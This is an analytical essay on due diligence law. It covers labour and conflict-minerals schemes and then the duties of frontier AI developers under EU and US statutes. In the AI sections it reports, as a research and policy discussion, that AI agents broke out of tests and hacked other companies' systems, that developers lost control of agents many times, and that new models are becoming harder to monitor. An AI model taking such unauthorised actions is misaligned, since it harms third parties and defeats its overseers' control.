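In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,134 garment workers by one count and 1,138 by Human Rights Watch's count. A few months later the government amended its labour law to require every factory with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee made up of equal numbers of workers and managers. Factory owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules and then did little to enforce them.

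Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, tested what happens when foreign buyers enforce such a law instead. She worked with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 mostly North American buyers, and randomly divided 84 of their suppliers, which employed nearly 92,000 workers, into two groups. In 41 factories, the Alliance trained four committee members for two days and had the committee draw up a plan of required activities. It then checked by email, phone and site visit for six months that the committee carried out the plan. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence moved closer to suspension, which would have lost it the business of all 29 buyers. The other 43 factories went through the programme after the study.

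About five months after the first visit, the committees under pressure met more often and did more risk assessments. Compliance with the law was 0.22 standard deviations higher than in the other factories. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the factories' scores are.) An index of physical safety and safety awareness was 0.16 standard deviations higher, mainly because the factories did better on a checklist that an independent assessor completed on the production floor. That is a small improvement, enough to move a factory from the middle of the range past about six in every hundred others if the scores follow a bell curve.

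Boudreau also examined clinic visitor logs from the 62 factories that could supply them. The share of workers seeking medical care was 15–16% lower where the committees were stronger. The official injury registers showed a slight increase there, which came from minor injuries. She interprets the two results together as a sign that workers were safer and more willing to report injuries, although the registers alone would have made the programme look harmful.

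The improvement did not reduce jobs or wages, and labour productivity did not measurably fall. At the third visit, about ten months after the first, compliance was still higher. The safety index was also still higher, but its difference was no longer statistically significant.

Boudreau found that factories with better management made most of the gains in compliance and safety. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. A due diligence law directs companies to their most dangerous suppliers first, and these may well be the least able to respond. The money and training that the EU directive calls on buyers to provide could help these suppliers more than another inspection.

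Because the trial used a lottery, it is the strongest evidence here that a process duty can reduce harm, but it covers only a narrow question. No worker died in the 84 factories during the study, so it gives no direct evidence on fatal accidents. Every factory already had properly elected worker representatives and a committee at least on paper, and setting these up often took months. The comparison factories were also under the Alliance's ordinary safety programmes, so the trial did not test the effects of those programmes. The Alliance was one of several funders, none of which could review or veto the paper.

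Boudreau describes two other studies of buyers' pressure on suppliers. Amengual and Distelhorst compared suppliers of the clothing company Gap that narrowly failed an audit with those that narrowly passed, and found that a failing grade improved compliance if Gap also threatened to cut orders. A study of multinationals in Costa Rica found that suppliers exposed to private labour standards lost sales and jobs, while their workers' earnings rose. The country gained overall, according to the study, but that gain would do little for the workers who lost their jobs.

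### The Accord and the Alliance

After Rana Plaza, European buyers signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with labour unions. It combined independent inspections with published figures on repairs, and signatories accepted legally binding arbitration. Several American retailers refused to join because of the arbitration and the unions' role, and soon set up their own scheme, the Alliance. Together the two schemes covered 60–70% of the country's garment sector, and the government oversaw the rest with help from the International Labour Organization.

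Both schemes differed from the audit at Ali Enterprises in what followed an inspection. The Alliance required repairs, and over five and a half years it suspended 179 factories, a large number for a group with 600 to 700 suppliers at a time. A supplier could not switch to a more lenient member of the group. The Accord went further by letting unions take buyers to arbitration if they broke their promises. This closes much of the gap left by Walmart's supply contracts, which its suppliers' workers could not enforce.

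Published repair figures are also better evidence than a count of audits, because they describe the condition of the building. If one report lists a missing fire door and a later one records that an engineer has seen it installed, outsiders learn something about workers' chances of escaping a fire, but not how many deaths the door prevented.

A comparison of the Accord with the Alliance could not show whether the Accord's binding terms caused whatever safety gains followed, because the two groups had different buyers and factories. Both also began after the same disaster, when the government and the whole industry were under intense pressure. Boudreau's trial can't show this either, since all its factories supplied Alliance members.

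### The American conflict-minerals rule

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to reduce the money that armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo made from minerals. It covers gold and three metals used in electronics: tin, tantalum and tungsten (the 3Ts). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, issued the detailed rule in 2012. Companies listed in the United States must ask where the minerals in their products come from, conduct due diligence in certain circumstances, and file a yearly report, starting in 2014. The rule allows them to buy minerals from Congo.

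Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, found that the share of certified smelters in companies' supply chains gradually rose after 2014, and that smelters gained customers once they were certified. The shift was stronger at companies whose filings more people downloaded, which suggests that they acted partly out of concern for their reputations. Certification matters at the smelter because nobody can tell where a metal was mined once it has been smelted.

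Many companies still do not know where their minerals come from. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, analysed a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports filed in 2023 (*Conflict Minerals*, 2024). It estimated that 62% of the companies that went on to conduct due diligence could not determine the source of their minerals, even though they had complied with the rule.

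Many companies stopped buying from the region altogether, and this seems to have done the most damage. Tracing tin to a particular Congolese mine was slow and costly, and most buyers could get tin elsewhere. In 2011 an electronics industry coalition formally refused 3T minerals from smelters that could not prove their supplies were conflict-free. A Malaysian smelter that had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin withdrew. The Congolese government had also banned small-scale mining in three provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, probably in response to the American law. Before the law, an estimated 785,000 miners in eastern Congo made their living from small-scale mining.

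Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended consequences of economic sanctions for human rights*, studied how this affected infant deaths. They used a 2013 household survey in which mothers reported births and deaths. They compared villages within 20 km of a 3T mine inside the targeted zone with villages near 3T mines outside the zone, and with villages inside the zone but far from any 3T mine. In the villages near 3T mines inside the zone, infant deaths rose from 60 to an estimated 146 per 1,000 births.

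An increase that large calls for caution, especially because the estimate relies on mothers' memories and comes from a single working paper. But other results support the explanation. The researchers found no increase near gold mines, which the boycott largely spared, and infant deaths fell near 3T mines outside the zone, where miners benefited from rising world prices. Mothers in the affected villages also had fewer health goods such as bed nets. The increase appeared even near mines that armed groups had not controlled, so families suffered where there was no armed group to cut off. The estimate covers the combined effects of the boycott and the government's ban, so it cannot separate the effect of the American rule from that of the Congolese reaction to it.

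Using an earlier survey, Parker and colleagues estimated that complying with the rule also cost more than 1,200 companies a total of nearly $1 billion by 2016.

### Did the rule reduce violence?

Researchers disagree about whether the rule achieved its purpose of reducing violence. The first statistical study, by Parker and Vadheim, used data up to 2012 and found that looting increased and that battles moved towards gold mines. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt repeated it in *More legislation, more violence?* (2018), with three more years of data and 2,282 mines instead of 659. Later studies, including *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026), examined longer-term effects. The table compares the main results.

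| Study | Data | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoop and colleagues | Eastern Congo, 2004–2015 | Targeted territories and others, before and after July 2010 | In territories with an average number of gold mines, battles up 44%, looting up 51%, violence against civilians up 28% | Ends a year after the first company filings |
| Baik and colleagues | Africa, 2010–2019 | Mining and other areas, in the countries the rule covers and elsewhere, before and after 2014 | Conflicts down about 35% in the covered countries' mining areas | Almost no data from before the law |
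| Rockmore and colleagues | Eastern Congo, 2004–2022 | Targeted territories and others, before and after July 2010 | Violent events 69% likelier in targeted territories with an average number of gold mines; no significant effect of 3T mines | Fighting may have spread into the comparison territories |

GAO also found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence, and found that violence had spread around small gold mines. These findings do not independently confirm the 2026 paper, because its authors work for the federal government and use the same data and period. The SEC disputed some of GAO's findings and methods, and GAO made adjustments that did not materially change its conclusions.

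The explanation for gold is fairly convincing. Gold is easy to carry and smuggle, while 3T ore is bulky, so when buyers shunned the 3Ts, armed groups had a reason to fight over gold mines instead. Baik and colleagues, who otherwise view the rule much more favourably, also found weak evidence of more conflict in eastern Congo where gold mining is common.

The main dispute is about the 3T mines, where Baik and colleagues found a significant fall in conflict after 2014. Rockmore and colleagues object that companies and armed groups began to react in 2010, so a study that starts that year compares two periods that were both affected by the law. The objection is sound, but it doesn't refute the finding that conflict fell after 2014. Violence around the mines may have risen when buyers left and then declined as certified trade returned. In that case, a study comparing the whole period since 2010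 with the years before could find little net change.

One of Rockmore and colleagues' checks leaves some room for this reading. When they group the territories by number of mines, their table gives negative coefficients for those with the fewest and the most 3T mines, which points to less violence there than in other targeted territories, although their text describes violence in those places as more likely. They answer another possible objection more convincingly. A new local monitor began recording more violence in 2017, which could have created the appearance of an increase, but the result for gold hardly changes when they leave out the events that only this monitor reported.

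On this evidence, the rule improved sourcing but probably worsened violence around gold mines, and its lasting effect around 3T mines is unclear. The evidence is poor support for the claim that due diligence brings peace. It also doesn't show that every supply chain law will backfire, since few industries have armed groups that can switch from one product to another.

### What set the more successful schemes apart

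In the schemes with measured improvements, workplaces dealt with hazards on their own sites. American plants planned changes to their own equipment, and the committees in Bangladesh inspected their own production floors. The conflict-minerals rule instead required an electronics company to learn about a mine it had never dealt with, through traders and smelters who might not know either.

They also gave the people in charge of the site a reason to improve it. A Bangladeshi factory could keep its customers by making its committee work, and the 29 buyers had agreed to act together if it did not. A Congolese miner had no similar way to keep his customers, because he could not prove where his ore came from and they had other sources. Such pressure therefore works best when the supplier can do what the buyer asks and will keep the buyer by doing it. This supports the EU directive's preference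 for suspending business with suppliers rather than ending it, provided that suspended suppliers get real help.

The trial also suggests that information from workers matters. In factories with stronger committees, meeting minutes were longer and recorded more decisions to act, and there were signs that workers reported more safety concerns. Boudreau found little evidence that the committees worked by increasing workers' bargaining power.

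These studies support some causal claims better than others. The trial shows that training, monitoring and the threat of lost orders together caused small safety gains, but not which of the three mattered. Bennear's comparison makes it likely that planning rules cut reported pollution. The claim that closeness to the danger and a way back explain why some schemes did better is much weaker, because it rests on a handful of schemes that differ in almost everything else. None of the studies tests the French or German law, so they can't show what a general duty covering all human rights does for a supplier's workers.

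From July 2029, the directive will bind companies above its size thresholds but not otherwise similar ones just below them. Researchers could estimate the directive's effects by comparing how conditions change at the two groups' suppliers, though they would have to exclude factories that supply both. They would also need records of injuries, wages and blocked exits from before 2029, which the directive does not require anyone to collect.

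## Due diligence rules that already apply to AI developers

The text of the EU directive does not exempt AI companies, though most discussion of it concerns mines, farms and factories. It may cover harm by a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), depending on the developer's sales, the right at stake and who was using the model at the time. Lawmakers have also written separate rules for these developers, and those of the EU and California are already in force.

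### Whether the EU directive covers an AI developer

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has 3,000 employees and sells AI services worth €2 billion a year in the EU. A non-EU company qualifies based on its EU turnover alone, so this developer would qualify once that turnover had exceeded €1.5 billion two years in a row. Its duties would not start before July 2029. A developer in Paris with the same staff and sales would not qualify, because an EU company also needs more than 5,000 employees. Headcount is a poor test for AI developers, since a fairly small staff can train a very capable model.

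The first right listed in the annex to the European Union directive is the right to life. The text gives the example of security guards who kill someone "due to a lack of instruction or control by the company", and makes clear that other cases can count. A developer could lose control of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, in much the same way. If the agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, the developer might argue that an accident is not an "abuse" of anyone's rights, but the guards example weakens that argument because the company's fault there is carelessness.

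A break-in at another company's servers is not in itself a human rights impact under the directive. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI tools and data, as Lecher reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). A theft of personal data might count, because the annex protects people's privacy. The directive also covers potential impacts, so a developer that learned from such an attack that its agents could get into a hospital would have found a risk to life and would have to act on it.

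The directive covers harm during training, testing or internal use because these are the developer's own operations. It also covers business partners that help develop the product, such as an outside laboratory that tests the model. This matters because the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has named independent evaluators among the organisations that lost control of agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

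Harm from a customer's misuse of a model probably falls outside the chain of activities. After production, the chain includes only partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company, and a customer who uses a model to design a poison does none of these. The definition may also exclude cloud companies that resell access to the model. Its upstream part mentions both goods and services, but its downstream part mentions only a "product", and access over the internet looks more like a service.

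A court is more likely to exclude misuse of a model from the developer's own operations, because if every harmful use of a product counted as part of its maker's operations, the directive's limits on downstream activities would have no effect. A victim's lawyer could still argue that releasing a dangerous model is the developer's own act. Article 10 requires companies to change their design and distribution practices where relevant, and the definition of stakeholders includes people whom a company's products directly affect. If misuse is excluded, the developer would have to check the working conditions of the people who label its training data, but not what its customers do with the model.

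### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act covers much of the misuse that the directive leaves out. Article 55 imposes process duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers must test these models, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

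A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out the steps. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework, analyses each systemic risk, adds safeguards and reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The developer may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Here the code is stricter than Principle 24 of the Guiding Principles, which only ranks harms against each other. However, the developer defines what is acceptable. The AI Office can object, but no law sets a numerical limit for it to enforce.

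Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, Elon Musk's company has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55, but it can show compliance in another way.

The difference matters for outside testing. Article 55 of the Act requires testing but does not specify who must do it. The code requires independent evaluators, with exceptions, for instance when a developer has searched for qualified ones and found none. Meta could therefore contest an obligation to use outside testers more easily than a signatory could. However, Virkkunen said that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar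 OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

It is also unclear whether the Act applies to a model that is still in testing, as one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On this reading, the developer's duty to prevent an escape becomes enforceable only after the escape. The Commission has some basis for acting earlier, because Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's development. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release.

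Of the two EU laws, the directive covers what happens in the developer's own laboratory but probably not misuse by customers, while the AI Act clearly covers misuse of a released model but may not cover work in the laboratory. A developer could owe duties under both from 2029. If those duties conflict, Article 1(3) of the directive gives priority to the law with the more extensive or more specific obligations, which for these risks will usually be the AI Act.

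### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, the framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose such a risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its handling of risks from internal use.

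Unlike the Massachusetts statute on toxic chemicals, SB 53 makes companies follow their plans. But a vague framework commits a developer to little and is hard to violate. The law is clearest on internal use, where the EU's position is disputed. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

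*California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The act's duties are mostly about writing, publishing and reporting, and none is a general duty to take that care. A court can ask whether a developer followed its own framework, but the act gives the court little basis for asking whether a competent developer would have chosen a safer one. New York lawmakers copied the finding almost word for word into their own law, the RAISE Act (New York State Senate text).

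New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York. It does not cover companies that only build applications on someone else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version has lower fines than the original proposal and omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protection of earlier drafts. In return, New York gets an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

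| Law | Trigger | Main steps | Who sets acceptable risk | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Systemic risk, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The developer, subject to objection by the AI Office | Independent evaluators under the code, with exceptions; the AI Office can run its own tests | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
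| California SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; the duties to publish a framework and to report on risks from internal use apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, publish a report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The developer | No required audit; the framework describes any use of outside assessors | $1 million per violation |
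| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | The developer | No required audit; a state oversight office | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million in the EU, while California would have to prove hundreds of violations of SB 53 to reach a similar sum. SB 53 gives outsiders no right to sue over a breach, but it lets employees sue if the developer retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic risk. This protection may be one of the law's more useful parts, because employees can see what a published framework leaves out.

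Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement that New York dropped. The audits' value will depend on what the auditors examine and who chooses them. An auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its own framework would pass a company that faithfully followed a weak one. An auditor may also find a danger and approve the company anyway, as the engineers did at Brumadinho.

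### The first enforcement actions

The Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 since 2 August 2026. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that the two companies had each told the Commission, before the public knew, that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

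On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Virkkunen described requests for information as the first step and said a formal investigation could follow, though some outlets already call this an investigation. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself, and the Commission can ultimately fine the developer or take the model off the market.

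Virkkunen told ECO that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. An AI developer may therefore file an incomplete report without hiding anything. A factory manager who locks the fire exits, by contrast, knows they are locked, and an inspector has to uncover what the manager is hiding.

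The EU therefore needs more people who can check developers' claims independently. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers began. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the unit, and that the Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The request is reasonable, since even whether Article 55 applies usually depends on a computing figure that the developer supplies.

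In the United States, 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI after the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued the company on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public about it. In its complaint, the state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

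The reported claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which are older and much broader than SB 53. This is probably because SB 53 does not clearly cover the attack. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but reports of the attack mention neither. The definition also includes some cases of a model deceiving its developer, but those are harder to prove. A nuisance claim lets the state sue over the danger itself. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", a term from negligence law. General law may therefore supply the standard of care that SB 53 mentions only in its findings.

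California is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, though a court might count differently. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also wants a judge to order changes such as secure testing environments and to make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices. These demands could cost the company far more.

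### Voluntary guidance and large-scale harm

The UN human rights office's B-Tech project offers voluntary guidance on applying the Guiding Principles to technology companies. The Principles include harm linked to a company's products through its business relationships, so this approach can cover customer misuse, which the directive omits. The OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI, also voluntary, adapts the OECD's general due diligence steps to companies that supply, develop or use AI.

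An approach built on the Guiding Principles has no separate category for catastrophe. A developer following it would rank mass death as the first risk to address, ahead of biased answers or lost jobs, but the approach does not specify how unlikely mass death must be before the developer may release a model.

Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap in American guidance. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, they observed that the voluntary framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described catastrophic risk as a challenge more than it gave detailed instructions for managing it. They proposed assessing this risk together with human rights harms, partly because catastrophes often hit disadvantaged people hardest. They also expected that courts and insurers might treat following NIST's guidance as part of due care,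 so the voluntary text could still help decide a lawsuit. They aimed to offer measurable processes for handling risks "even if the probability and consequences of those risks cannot be measured yet". That is a sensible aim for early guidance, but measuring processes without measuring the risks makes box-ticking more likely.

The Alan Turing Institute in London proposed that developers combine human rights due diligence with an assurance case (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*). An assurance case is a structured argument that the evidence justifies claims about a system, such as that it is safe, and is close to what engineers call a safety case. The institute wrote the proposal for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its brief to the institute also called for pre-emptive measures where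 high risks "cannot be mitigated". However, much of the evidence in the proposed assurance case consists of actions the project team has taken, so a weak case could still amount to a list of completed tasks.

### Turning the Guiding Principles into model tests

In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) tried to make the Guiding Principles' criteria measurable. An evaluator first picks a use of the model and the tasks within it that could affect someone's rights. The evaluator then designs a measure for each criterion, using the share of bad outputs to estimate likelihood, a score of how bad each output is to estimate scale, and differences between social groups to help estimate scope. Finally, the evaluator interprets the results for each right, taking into account how often people perform the task.

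In a test of this method on political journalism, five publicly available models had to write about Donald Trump's false claim, in a 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. A model could harm readers' access to information by repeating the claim uncorrected, leaving it out, or denying it without evidence. The test also assessed whether one-sided reporting threatened freedom of thought. Outsiders can use the results to compare models, which they could not do with a general promise to respect rights.

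The method suits frequent harms that an editor can correct, but it is much harder to apply to catastrophic ones. Raman and colleagues do not measure remediability, because it depends on the organisation using the model, and consider it only in the final analysis. That works for errors in a news story, but when a model could help someone make a pathogen, remediability matters most because nobody can undo the deaths.

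Rare harms are also difficult to measure by counting bad outputs. If 1,000 test runs produce none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That could mean up to 30,000 bad outputs over 10 million uses. Raman and colleagues recognise that a rare harm in a common task may be a substantial risk, but an evaluator would need far more runs, or a different kind of evidence, to rule out such a harm. Their method also starts from how people use a deployed model, so it would not have tested the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were still inside OpenAI.

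## Whether process duties suit catastrophic AI risk

Due diligence developed around harms such as factory fires and polluted rivers, which happen often enough for people to learn from them and usually leave someone who can complain. An AI catastrophe might happen only once, and the damage may be impossible to repair. A duty to take proper care could still be the best rule available, because the same uncertainty about what the danger is and which safeguards work would affect any other rule.

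### The case for a process duty

Cary Coglianese, who developed the theory of management-based regulation with Lazer, has since applied it to AI with the computer scientist Colton Crum. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare fixed rules to guardrails, which keep traffic on a road that someone has already mapped. They prefer "leashes", which require a company to keep monitoring its AI system and correct it, but leave the system room to develop.

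To write a good fixed rule, a regulator must know in advance which designs or outcomes are dangerous, and developers know more about this than regulators do. Small changes in training can greatly alter what a model does. It is also much harder to design a test for a general-purpose model, because it has no single use. A regulator can test AI-assisted brakes like any other brakes, but a general-purpose model might write software for one user and explain virology to another.

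Fixed rules also go out of date quickly. Anthropic (2026) says that language models were essentially chat programs in September 2023, when it wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. By February 2026 they could browse the web, run code and use computers. A 2023 rule on what a chatbot may tell its users would not have covered most of the dangers of such agents, while a duty to look for new dangers would have covered them without amendment.

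Due diligence also gives priority to catastrophic harms, because Principle 24 of the Guiding Principles ranks harms by severity. A developer could not put off work on pathogen risks just because it receives more complaints about biased answers. The duty also extends to very unlikely disasters, at least for states, because the 2001 articles on hazardous activities cover them.

Process duties require more care when the danger is greater, as they do for a state that licenses a reactor. Coglianese and Crum likewise want stricter duties for systems that could do more harm or have already caused trouble. These might include more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results or even a regulator's approval of the company's management plan, at which point the process duty would begin to resemble a licence.

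The article cites evidence that process duties can work, including a fall in foodborne illness after American regulators required food producers to plan for contamination. It also concedes that companies may just "go through the motions" unless someone audits them. But its three main examples of AI harm are a pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, a girl's suicide after she saw disturbing material on social media, and biased classification software. In each case, people could investigate afterwards and demand changes. The article makes a good case for process duties in AI generally, but does not establish that they are enough for catastrophic risks.

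### Learning from failures that people survive

A process duty improves through correction. Coglianese and Crum describe a cycle in which a company plans, acts, checks the results and adjusts. After a self-driving car hit a pedestrian on a dark road in Arizona in 2018, investigators found that its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. Developers can apply that lesson to later cars. If a model helped someone release a pathogen that killed hundreds of millions of people, the lesson would come too late for them, and there might be nobody left to apply it.

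Defenders can reply that developers don't have to wait for a catastrophe, because they can learn from tests and near misses. The aviation industry does this, and American regulators let people anonymously report dangerous behaviour by pilots. In 2026, AI agents under test at several organisations took unauthorised actions, so developers and regulators learned of a danger before it had killed anyone.

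This reply works for dangers that give such warnings. An agent may well overstep its permissions in small ways before it does so in a large one. But a person who uses a model to make a pathogen might attract no attention until the attack succeeds, so there would be no near miss to learn from.

### Remedy after mass death

Under the Guiding Principles, a company should remedy harm it has caused, even if it was careful. After mass death there might be no claimants, no working court and no company able to pay. The threat of compensation also becomes a weaker deterrent well before that point. A company worth €200 billion can lose no more than that, whether it causes €200 billion of damage or €20 trillion, so the threat gives it no reason to avoid the additional damage.

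Due diligence exists mainly to prevent harm, but for ordinary harms the duty to provide a remedy also protects people when prevention fails. If a catastrophic harm cannot be remedied, people's protection depends entirely on prevention, so the standard for prevention needs to be higher than it would be for a polluted river.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes another answer, which is to let people sue AI companies over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". After such a disaster, there would still be victims able to sue and a company able to pay.

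### Whether anyone can verify a safeguard

AI developers cannot check whether a model is dangerous as simply as an inspector can check whether a fire exit opens. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

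The problem also arises outside biology. On the web page that records changes to its policy, Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had passed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement had become more subjective than the company would like.

With this much uncertainty, a duty of adequate care can easily become procedural, because a court may resort to checking whether the developer did what other developers do.

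Coglianese and Crum think that management-based rules are most useful when harms are hidden or ill-defined, and may often be the only practical option. They are right that a performance rule would not solve the problem, because a regulator would need the same missing measurements to enforce it. But lawmakers can still decide who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear. In the ambiguous cases, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards anyway. A law could require every developer to treat a model as dangerous unless the developer can show otherwise. In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice refused to read such a reversal of the burden of proof into the precautionary principle, so legislators would have to write it into the law.

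Even that rule would help only if the stricter safeguards exist. Anthropic quotes a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, describes its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under the existing AI statutes, the developer usually sets its own limit. It can also keep its voluntary rules separate from its legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices align with Californian and EU requirements. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it defines and manages the most serious risks, and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI could presumably drop those practices without breaking any of these laws.

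Separate limits are risky even if every developer is honest. Suppose ten developers build similar models, each with a true 1% chance of causing a disaster, and each developer will release its model only if it estimates the chance at below 0.5%. Their estimates will differ, and the public's safety will depend on the most optimistic developer, because one estimate below 0.5% is enough to put a dangerous model on the market.

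A developer may also have reasons not to discover that it has passed its own limit. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Passing a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts this behaviour in a firm that expects to find something expensive.

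The best argument against having a regulator set the limits is that it would probably have set the wrong ones. Even Anthropic found its own thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. That is a good reason to revise limits often and ask developers for advice, but it doesn't justify giving the final decision to the company that profits from releasing the model.

### Competition and Anthropic's pledge to pause

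If competition led every AI developer to cut its safety testing from three months to three weeks, three weeks might come to look like reasonable care.

The best-known example of this pressure is Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that requirement. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause, although the policy does not oblige it to.

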